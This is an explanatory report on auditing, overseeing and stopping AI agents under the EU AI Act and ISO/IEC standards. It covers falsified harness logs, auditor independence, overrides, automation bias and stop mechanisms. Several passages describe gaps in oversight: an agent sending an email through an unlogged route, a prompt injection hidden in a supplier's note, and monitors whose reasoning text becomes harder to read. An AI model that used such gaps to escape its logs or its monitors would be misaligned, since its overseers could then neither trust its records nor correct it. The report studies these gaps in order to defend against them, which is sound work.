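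In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes false records written by a harness, the software that runs an AI agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the record of what happened. They added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, then made aider omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs. This result was predictable, because a hash chain only detects changes made after a record is written.

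Their survey of existing software is more informative. None of the 16 agent frameworks keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that allows only additions, but the framework writes it, and the other 13 keep nothing of the kind. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another vendor gave the same classification for 15 of the 16. Human annotators checked some of the survey's other findings, but not this one.

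Records can also lose events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader with only the records couldn't have told which ones were misleading.

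Reading more carefully is only a partial solution. The researchers altered 115 records in one place each, after checking that the changes were hard to spot. Of the three AI models that read the records, the one best at telling altered from honest records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the honest ones as altered. A human panel did worse, flagging 37% and 10% respectively. Newer models may be better at spotting clumsy additions, but a clean omission leaves no trace in the record for them to detect.

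Checking against a second record, which the harness did not write, worked much better. The test environment kept its own ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and a program compared it with the harness's record to find messages that had been omitted or invented. The researchers fixed all the rules in advance for one set of runs, in which this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. However, the researchers controlled the ledger. In a real company, the second record's value as evidence would depend on how independent its keeper is.

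The manufacturer already has a good second record in its bank's list of payments, where the missing payment would appear. The loan system is harder to check because a credit score never leaves the bank. The nearest equivalent is probably the separate system that receives applications, since every application should match one score in the log.

### Checking a claim against the records

Even good records can fail to answer a question if nobody has stated the question precisely. Zhao and colleagues propose that a claim about an agent is auditable only if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

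- the policy, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" fails this test. "A person approves every external email" is better but still too vague. Zhao and colleagues rewrite it in a worked example with invented records. The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For the claim to be true, a signed-in person must have approved each one beforehand, through a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The evidence is in the agent's log, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every external email passes through.

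In one case, the agent's log contains a confirmation given in the chat window, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email is enough to contradict the claim. The invoice log has a similar weakness if the agent itself recorded the manager's approval. An investigator would want a record from the firm's login or authorisation system that ties the approval to the exact amount and account number.

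In another case, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four. The log still passes verification. The agent may have sent the fourth email through an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor should mark that email "undecidable" and name the record that would settle the matter.

It is therefore much easier to show that an agent broke a rule than that it always kept one. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a simple model. Two versions of March could leave identical records. In the first, the agent followed the rule throughout. In the second, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. An auditor who sees only these records must reach the same verdict in both, so "supported" would be wrong in the second. The auditor can give a verdict of "supported" only if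 an independent record would have revealed the extra email. The proof assumes that independent record-keepers are accurate and that the audited company can't tamper with their records, which is not always true of a real gateway.

The same applies to the bank's rule that staff review every loan above €20,000. One unreviewed loan disproves the claim that they always do. To confirm the claim, the supervisor would need a full list of loans above that amount from a system other than the one under audit. Article 12 doesn't help much because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which records settle a particular claim or who should write them. A standard could do so by requiring a named second record-keeper for each type of consequential action.

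### Who does the audit

Companies often audit their own systems. Verma and colleagues note that internal audits can improve a product before release, but outsiders don't find them credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results. Under Article 43, most providers of high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education assess their own systems, as the loan software company does. Verma and colleagues therefore overstate the role of notified bodies when they describe them as the external auditors of these systems.

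Calling an auditor "independent" is also imprecise. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. The principal scale (P) concerns who controls the auditor. The substrate scale (S) measures how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit. The evidence scale (E) concerns who could have falsified the records without detection.

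| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the two AI systems share | E: what the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
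| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most the same cloud | Signed records, with hashes that an outsider holds |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI model, plus fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat | Records from hardware that certifies which program wrote them |

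The S scale matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves. If the manufacturer's auditor checks the payment agent with another agent built on the same model, both may miss the same things. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note that fools the first agent will tend to fool the second. If each misses a given fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss it is:

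p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10%, two reviewers whose misses are independent will both miss the fault 1% of the time. If their misses are perfectly correlated, the figure stays at 10% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Real systems fall in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both reviewers would miss the fault about 5% of the time. Buying the second agent from a different vendor therefore helps less than one might expect, although the judges in that study were rating text, not auditing. A person who repeats the check by hand shares none of the listed components, so the problem applies only where the auditor relies on AI.

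The audit's overall grade is its lowest score, because someone who wants an undeserved pass will attack the weakest point. Suppose an internal team uses a second agent of the same model family and reads logs that the provider controls. Its audit scores 1 on P, 0 on S and 1 on E, so the grade is 0. Now suppose an outside firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed-rule program to match the invoices, and hardware-certified records. Its audit scores 2, 3 and 3, so the grade is 2.

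Taking the lowest score assumes that a 2 on one scale is worth about the same as a 2 on another, and there is no good reason to think so. In the paper's model, an internal team with excellent tools and evidence (1, 3, 3) catches more faults in the worst case than an audit that meets the proposed minimum for high-risk systems (2, 2, 2). Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the model's numbers rather than measuring them, so its percentages don't estimate how real audits perform. They recommend publishing all three scores, which is more useful than the single grade.

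A log with signatures and regularly lodged hashes reaches grade 2 on E. Grade 3 would also expose a harness that someone had secretly modified to lie, because the hardware's certificate would identify the wrong program. It would not recover SWE-agent's missing replies, since the genuine program left them out. The protocol therefore separately requires each important record to state what it covers: whether the observation finished, which cases it was drawn from, and what was excluded and why. For example, if a program reads only the first eight megabytes of a file, the resulting hash may be valid but is evidence only about that part. A coverage statement helps, but it depends on the writer knowing what is missing.

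### What the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42006 leave open

Ghanem and Al-Bander find that the AI Act partly addresses P and barely addresses the other two. Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident, so logs the provider can edit satisfy it. The draft European logging standard has a clause on log protection, but the standard is voluntary. Article 43 governs who assesses a system but doesn't address what AI tools the assessor uses or whether anyone could have falsified the evidence.

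The paper scores self-assessment under Article 43 as 1 on P and assessment by a notified body as 3. Both scores seem generous, and 0 and 2 would often fit the paper's own definitions better. A 1 requires a second team, but the Act allows the people who built the loan software to check it themselves. A 3 requires a third party to appoint and pay the auditor, but the Act generally lets the provider choose its notified body, and the provider normally pays the fee.

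ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, such as those built to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO sells the text, and the rest of this paragraph relies on Ghanem and Al-Bander's summary of it. According to them, the standard regulates the impartiality of certification bodies, which belongs to P, but does not cover S or E. If so, a certifier could meet the standard while using the same AI model as its client and accepting logs that the client can rewrite.

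The gap matters less when an auditor interviews staff and checks that the software company has a procedure for testing updates, because this work doesn't depend heavily on the logs. It is more serious if the certifier has an AI tool read thousands of log entries to decide whether staff followed the procedure. Certification bodies could report their scores on all three scales without waiting for the standard to change.

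Other rules have the same gap. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the city's definition of an independent auditor concerns only P. The British government's September 2026 toolkit for managing AI risks in the public sector calls for logging and for testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but not for tamper-evident logs.

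### How much the auditor can see

An independent auditor may be unable to interpret a log even if it is complete and unaltered. For example, the payment log contains an account number, but the auditor needs the supplier register to see that it is the wrong one. Verma and colleagues report that missing or poor documentation is a common obstacle to audits, partly because developers see writing it as slow and optional.

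*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) links the confidence an audit deserves to the access the auditor had. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, companies whose models are at most about a year behind the best available. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
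|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, including its reasoning text; the ability to switch safety filters off; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
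| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; detailed logs with cryptographic proof of origin; the right to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; inspection of hardware and model weights; visits at short notice by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

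Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They expected AAL-3 no earlier than 2027 and AAL-4 perhaps late that year, both only with significant investment. They call their cost figures very uncertain.

Auditors get proof of where logs came from starting at AAL-3, and tamper-evident logging only at AAL-4. At the first two levels, they may be reading logs that the company could have edited, and such logs score 1 on the E scale. An AAL-2 auditor partly makes up for this by repeating a sample of the company's tests and asking staff how they make decisions in practice. These checks are a reasonable way to find carelessness, but they aren't designed to catch a company determined to deceive.

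Some of this access may become less valuable. Monitors commonly review an agent's actions and its reasoning text, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead. The public version of a model may be well controlled while employees use an internal version with wider permissions and fewer filters. A company can also change a system's instructions, filters or tools without changing the model, so that last month's audit no longer describes the system in use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and to expire automatically when something important changes.

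Payment is also a problem, because an auditor may worry that a harsh report will lose it the next contract, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues don't settle on an alternative for lower levels, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit. This is difficult in a small field where many experts have worked for those companies, so some of these experts could contribute as subcontractors if they disclosed their interests.

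### The case against wider access

Companies have good reasons not to show auditors everything. A scoring method may be the loan software company's main asset, and an auditor who has studied it may work for a competitor next. Frontier developers have the same worry about their training methods. Confidentiality agreements reduce the risk but don't remove it, because auditors will still remember useful ideas.

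Brundage and colleagues reply that other industries already manage the risk to trade secrets. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may examine the target's secrets in an isolated environment, but it takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Auditors can similarly divide the work so that none of them sees everything. For high-risk systems in the EU, the dispute over trade secrets is mostly about private auditors, because the law already gives supervisory authorities access. They can demand the documentation, the training data and the logs under the provider's control, and must keep them confidential. They can demand source code only when they need it to assess conformity and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

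Security is a stronger objection, at least for the most capable models. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Every additional person or computer with access gives thieves another target. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. Export controls may also bar foreign auditors from seeing some information.

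The proposed solution is a secure environment in which auditors can run tests but can't take the model away, and the company can't watch the tests and prepare for them. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The trial is encouraging but doesn't show that the approach works for full access to a leading model. The objection is much weaker for logs, because an auditor can establish whether a manager approved a payment without access to the model's weights.

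Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. A large AI developer can afford $300,000 for an audit, but a small firm that sells loan software to three banks may not. An audit of one credit-scoring system should cost less than an audit of a frontier developer, although Brundage and colleagues give no figure for it. They propose matching the level of the audit to the harm that a mistaken audit could do. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly suggest making log records tamper-evident only if the auditor's opinion depends on them, which saves money and reduces the amount of personal data in permanent records.

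Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations would gain work if companies adopted the proposal, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's support for auditing. But outside scrutiny does find problems. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published by METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its own agents.

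Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. Otherwise a company would benefit from withholding a damaging log. They propose independent arbitration when the auditor and the company disagree about whether a reason is adequate.

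## Overriding, reversing and limiting a running system

An audit may explain a bank's loan refusal three months later, but the applicant would rather have had someone correct it at the time. Adjustability is the ability to correct or limit a system while it is in use. It takes five forms, and a system can have some without the others.

| Form | What the bank does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
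| Disregard | A loan officer ignores the score and decides from the file | One decision, while the output stays as it was |
| Override | The officer replaces "refuse" with "approve" | One output |
| Reverse | The officer withdraws a refusal that has gone out and reopens the application | One output and what followed from it |
| Narrow | A manager bars approvals above €20,000 without a second review | What the system may do from now on |
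| Change the model | The software company retrains the model on corrected incomes | Every later score |

Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act covers the first three. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act doesn't define these verbs, so the table gives them their ordinary meaning. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a separate clause for each, numbered 5.7.2 to 5.7.4. This description relies on DIN's free contents list; DIN sells the full text from €105.20.

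Disregarding a score has no effect if the system still sends out the refusal letter automatically at 6 p.m. An override needs a field for the new decision, and every other component has to use what the officer enters there. If the letter program copied the old decision an hour earlier, the applicant still gets a refusal. Reversal is the hardest of the three, because the bank has to know what has already happened as a result of the refusal, such as a letter to the applicant or a message to the broker.

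Recital 73 of the Act calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. Article 14(4)(d) doesn't mention limits on what a system may do, and recitals explain a law but impose no duties of their own.

Such a limit is more reliable if the bank's payment interface enforces it than if the manufacturer only writes it into its payment agent's instructions. Language models sometimes fail to follow instructions, and a forged invoice may contain text designed to make the agent ignore a rule such as "never pay more than €10,000 without approval". If the interface rejects every payment above €10,000 that lacks a manager's approval, the limit holds whatever the agent generates.

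### Who builds the controls and who uses them

Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change this wording.

Besides providing controls, the measures must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly (Article 14(4)(a) and (c)). If the loan officer can override a score of 412, they also need to know what 412 means, and perhaps that the system is unreliable for self-employed applicants.

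Article 26(2) requires the bank to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is easy to overlook. Officers who must justify every override to a manager, but never have to justify accepting a score, have less power in practice than they appear to have on screen.

VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the provider must also assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation. A supervisor can read this assessment, but the provider writes it before knowing how each bank will staff the work. Suppose the documentation relies on bank staff reviewing every refusal, and a bank has two officers for 900 refusals a day. Each officer would have one minute per refusal in a working day of seven and a half hours.

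The draft standard's clauses on this problem include "Overload and conflict" and, on measures left to the deployer, "Limitations on residual risk". If the second caps the risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's staff, it could be one of the most useful clauses in the document. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will affect the bank mostly through the instructions for use.

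The draft also sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- In retrospective review, someone checks outputs afterwards. A credit manager might reread 50 refusals every Friday.
- In alert-triggered intervention, the system or a monitor calls for a person, for instance when an applicant's stated income is a twelfth of last year's.
- In continuous monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs.

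Retrospective review takes few resources and suits decisions that the bank can still correct when it reviews them on Friday. Alerts mean that staff don't have to watch the system constantly, but someone has to anticipate the fault. An alert for implausible incomes would have caught the confusion between monthly and yearly figures, while an alert for missing documents would not. Continuous monitoring can catch faults that nobody anticipated, but it requires a person who stays attentive for hours and can act fast enough. The draft includes a clause for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

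A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, divides oversight differently, by whether a person approves each action beforehand ("human in the loop") or can only reverse it afterwards ("human on the loop"). It generally recommends prior approval for high-risk systems. The deployer chooses between the two, and the provider has to build the mechanisms for whichever the deployer needs. None of the draft's three headings names prior approval of every action, so a provider that follows both texts will have to work out where AESIA's preferred arrangement fits.

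The public enquiry on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, so the clauses may still change.

### Handing a triage queue to a nurse

These texts require that a person be able to take control, but the process of taking control can go wrong. ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes that process in detail. It covers controllability, the degree to which a human or other outside agent can observe a system's state and move the system to another state. ISO/IEC published it in April 2024 as a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. The definitions used here come from the public sample of the late draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023).

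In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI system sorts arriving patients into five categories, from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait). The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. A separate supervising program normally accepts the categories and updates the queue every minute. At 2:10 a.m., a faulty monitor starts reporting normal oxygen levels for everyone, and a nurse decides to take over.

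In the specification's terms, the nurse is about to become the controller, an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control. Until now the supervising program has had that role. A control point is a part of the system's interface, such as a switch or function, where a control can be applied. The triage system has four:

- the category of each patient;
- the order of the queue;
- the switch between automatic and manual ranking;
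- the oxygen level below which a patient counts as urgent.

The span of control is the set of control points that a controller can use for a specific purpose. The nurse's span might cover the first three. The hospital might reserve the fourth for the department's medical director, because it affects every later patient.

A transfer of control consists of engagement, in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and disengagement, in which a controller releases them. The nurse engages by signing in, pressing "take over" and confirming, and the supervising program disengages by releasing the queue.

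The order of these steps matters. If the program releases the queue at 2:14 and the nurse confirms at 2:16, nobody controls the queue for two minutes, and a patient with chest pain who arrives at 2:15 gets no category. If the nurse takes over while the program is still active, she may move a man from category 4 to category 2, only for the program to move him back a minute later. A better design keeps the program working until the nurse confirms, and removes its access to the queue at that moment.

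According to a note in the draft, a transfer does not itself apply any control. When the nurse confirms, the 14 people in the waiting room still have categories that may be based on false readings, and their situation does not improve until she changes a category.

During the transfer, the nurse may also not know whose readings were false, and the program cannot detect whether she is at the desk or has run to help a colleague. ISO/IEC classes uncertain states as unsafe. By that definition, the triage system isn't in a safe state while it is unclear whether she or the program is ranking the patients.

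In the specification, the cost of control covers the resources a controller spends and the effects on the outside world, while the cost of transferring control is separate. Here the transfer takes two minutes. If the nurse then rechecks all 14 patients at two minutes each, control takes another 28 minutes, during which new arrivals wait longer. If the screen marks the five patients whose category depended on an oxygen reading, she needs only ten minutes. The hospital could therefore make the override much more useful by showing which data each category relied on, without changing the override function itself.

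Handing control back needs the same care, because the supervising program may erase the nurse's corrections if it recalculates every category when she signs out at 7 a.m.

Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, but under ISO/IEC TS 8200 the controller may be another program. A hospital could therefore have a well-designed transfer of control from one program to another and still fall short of the Act. According to its scope, a planned companion document, ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, extends TS 8200 and covers human control and monitoring throughout a system's life. The draft, which was open for comment until 16 February 2026, offers guidance rather than requirements, so it gives an assessor less to test against.

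### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

The nurse in this example noticed the fault, but if the system had ranked the previous 300 patients well, she might have accepted the next 14 categories without checking them. This tendency to trust a machine's output too much is called automation bias.

Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still have it. The draft standard has one clause on awareness and another on testing for the bias, and the second appears to go further than the Act. Together, the clauses take up less than one of the draft's roughly 29 pages.

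*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test oversight. One is a checklist, on which an auditor confirms that the overseers have had training and been told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. The other is an experiment, in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count how many faulty outputs the overseers notice and how often they override them correctly.

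A checklist costs little, and a small company can complete it without hiring a psychologist. But a bank could tick every box even if its officers approve whatever the screen shows. An experiment measures what the law actually requires, but it costs much more. It needs people who can design and interpret user studies, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It's also unclear how often a company would have to repeat the experiment, such as after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

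That order seems doubtful for automation bias, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer. An auditor who reads that all 12 loan officers completed the training has no obvious reason to ask for more evidence. It would be more sensible to require some experimental evidence whenever the provider's risk assessment relies on a person to catch errors.

AESIA describes a fairly simple way for deployers to test and train their staff. The provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the guide's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The mode works only in test environments, because a planted error in real use could hurt someone.

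The results should include both the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly reject. People can do badly on both. In a study by Dai and colleagues, a human panel reading AI agents' records missed most of the altered ones and flagged some unaltered ones, although spotting altered records is a different task from reviewing loans or triage.

False alarms matter more than one might expect, because most outputs of a decent system are correct. Suppose a loan officer reviews 200 test applications, 20 of them with planted errors. She catches 12 of the errors, or 60%, and wrongly overturns 9 of the 180 correct decisions, or 5%. If the real system gets 2% of decisions wrong, then in 1,000 applications:

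- she corrects 12 of the 20 wrong decisions and misses 8;
- she overturns 49 of the 980 correct decisions.

The bank ends up with 57 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if the system had worked alone. Her review may still be worthwhile if the 12 errors she corrects are much more harmful than the 49 she introduces. But a test that measured only the 60% of system errors she corrected would have missed the increase in total errors.

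Twenty planted errors are also too few for a firm conclusion. With 12 caught out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%, compared with about 53% to 67% for 120 out of 200. A bank could reach 200 by pooling several officers' results, but that would hide a weak officer. People probably look harder when they know they are being tested, so the measured rate is likely to be too high.

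Ordinary logs can't replace such a test. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the person took, and a bank can use these records to calculate how often its officers override the system. But an override rate of 0.5% could mean either that the system is excellent or that the officers aren't paying attention.

Planting errors is difficult for some decisions because they have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. An unfair loan refusal is often harder to define than a wrong insulin dose, so two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the officer should have overridden the refusal.

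### When an adjustment creates a new system

The Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or purpose. It treats the modified system as a new one, which needs its own conformity assessment. If the deployer makes the change, the deployer becomes the provider of the modified system under Article 25 and takes on all of a provider's duties.

A single override falls well short of a substantial modification because it changes only one output. Narrowing a system or changing its model might qualify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff then use the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feed it their performance reviews and attendance records, and add a function that analyses videos of candidates. If the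 initial assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

In a less obvious variant, the staff only adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplied. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews, and the system may treat some groups worse than before. Schnurr does not settle this case and refers to the European Commission's guidelines, which were in preparation in June 2026.

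This uncertainty gives deployers a reason not to use the controls they have. If the bank notices that its system undervalues part-time income, it could correct the weight the same afternoon. But if its lawyers fear that the correction would make the bank the provider, the bank may wait three months for the software company to act. The Act would then discourage the human intervention that Article 14 is supposed to enable.

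The provider can solve most of this problem in advance by deciding which settings the deployer may change and within what range, testing the system across that range, and including the results in the initial assessment. Changes inside the range are then foreseen. The bank might be allowed to set the limit on automatic approvals anywhere from zero to €50,000, and to adjust the weight of part-time income by up to a fifth in either direction. Under a similar rule in the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them beforehand and documented them.

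As Schnurr points out, providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one avoids later assessments, but it can also win approval for changes that nobody has properly examined, so an assessor should ask for test results at the ends of each range as well as at the default setting.

When a change falls outside the assessment, the new conformity assessment may take less work than it sounds. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules says that nobody has to repeat tests on aspects a modification doesn't affect. The guide isn't binding, but it offers a sensible way to keep the work in proportion to the correction.

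Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list examples of changes that do and don't count, as existing guidance for medical software does. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared, and they would benefit from clear and generous exemptions. The request for examples is still reasonable, because small deployers have the most trouble with a vague threshold. His proposed typology also covers changes to safeguards and human oversight. A bank that dropped its second review of large loans might affect the system's compliance without changing the software.

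A harder problem arises when several systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The provider of the first system releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the provider declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system, which nobody has changed, was calibrated to the old scores and may now warn too late about some patients.

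None of the individual assessments would reveal this. The hospital needs someone who learns of the update before it takes effect and can adjust the alarm thresholds or delay the update. If each vendor has built controls only for its own product, there may be no one with both the information and the control points to do so.

### When an action cannot be undone

Article 14(4)(d) refers to reversing the system's output, but this may not reverse the output's effects. The bank can change "refused" to "approved" in its records three weeks later, but by then someone else may have bought the house. The manufacturer's agent can mark its payment of €18,400 as cancelled, but this doesn't recover the money if the forger has already withdrawn it. A doctor can correct an insulin dose on the screen, but can't remove insulin the patient has already injected.

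AESIA says it prefers approval beforehand in high-risk uses mainly because their effects are hard to reverse. In its insulin example, a doctor has to validate or adjust each proposed dose before the patient fills the pump. The Act requires something similar for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though other law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The draft standard's clause headed "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" suggests that the system itself should block the result until they have confirmed it, and such a block is easier to test than an instruction to staff.

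Prior approval, however, stops only the errors that the approver notices. If a doctor catches 60% of wrong doses, the other 40% still reach the patient. A second doctor who also catches 60% would cut that to 16% if the two made their mistakes independently, but more would get through if both tend to trust the same screen for the same reason.

Two other measures, delays and fixed limits, depend less on people paying attention. A delay leaves time to cancel an action that would otherwise be irreversible. The manufacturer could hold every payment to a new account number for 24 hours, which would give the real supplier time to reply to a query. A patient who needs insulin now can't wait, so a fixed limit is more useful there. If the pump can't deliver more than a set amount per hour, the limit still applies when the system proposes ten times the right dose and a tired doctor approves it. A few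 patients may need more, so someone has to be able to raise the limit for them without removing it for everyone.

A provider could make its system's controls checkable by listing each kind of action the system can take, the point after which nobody can reverse it, and the control that applies before that point. For a payment agent, that point is when the bank releases the money, not when the agent prepares the instruction. An assessor could then trigger each action in a test environment, try to reverse it just before the stated point, and check whether the reversal works, which for a payment means that the money stays in the account.

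## What counts as stopping an AI system

If a payment agent keeps making mistakes, someone has to stop the agent itself, not just block its payments one at a time. The AI Act's stop-button rule, Article 14(4)(e), requires that overseers of a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation "or interrupt the system" so that it halts in a safe state.

The article probably requires a way to stop the system, since under Recital 73 the overseer should be able to "stop the system if it does not perform as intended". But that is only a recital, and the "or" in the article leaves room for a provider to argue that a control for slowing the system down counts as intervention, so no stop is needed. A provider that accepts the duty still has to decide who can trigger the stop, what has to cease, and what condition the stop should leave the system in.

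### Who can trigger the stop

Article 14(4) gives this ability to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". At the bank, those are the officers and managers it has chosen. A cashier who notices that the system has refused every applicant since lunch may have no way to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may start again.

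Escalators work on the opposite principle, since anyone nearby may press the stop button, but this doesn't guarantee that someone will. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may well have made the difference, since the button was there both times, but two incidents can't prove it.

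If anyone can stop an AI system, some people will do it by mistake or out of malice. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on a stranger's instructions. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

A sensible rule would let more people stop a system when a needless stop would do less harm. An hour's pause in loan decisions does little harm, so a bank could let any employee stop the system but only a manager restart it. A system that monitors patients needs a shorter list of people who may stop it and a check on their identity.

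### What has to cease

The Act doesn't define "halt". AESIA reads the provision as requiring a mechanism for deactivating the system, an associated procedure, or both. Deactivation is a reasonable starting point, but for an agent it has to cover:

- actions that the agent would otherwise start next;
- actions already in progress;
- actions that it has scheduled or passed to other software;
- other agents that it has started.

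Scheduled actions are easy to miss. If the manufacturer's agent has told the bank to make a payment at midnight, switching the agent off at 5 p.m. will not prevent the payment, because the bank's computers will carry out the instruction without the agent. A stop function therefore needs a list of outstanding instructions and a way to cancel them.

The system also has to stay stopped. Companies often run a supervising program that restarts any software that crashes. Such a program could treat the stop as a crash and restart the system seconds later.

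Sometimes a stop has to apply to only one customer. If the loan software company serves 40 banks from the same servers, one bank's stop button should halt only that bank's decisions. The company also needs a wider stop for faults that affect all the banks.

### Safe, unsafe and uncertain states

The Act doesn't define "safe state" either. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines it in terms of unwanted consequences and loss of control. This standard is the published version of the specification whose terms describe the nurse's takeover of the triage queue.

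The note that counts uncertain states as unsafe makes this definition much stricter. Suppose the bank's screen displays "stopped" as soon as the officer presses the button, before the scoring program confirms it. The system may well have halted, but nobody knows, so it counts as unsafe. An assessor can test for this by disconnecting the scoring program and pressing the button. The screen should then show that the stop is unconfirmed.

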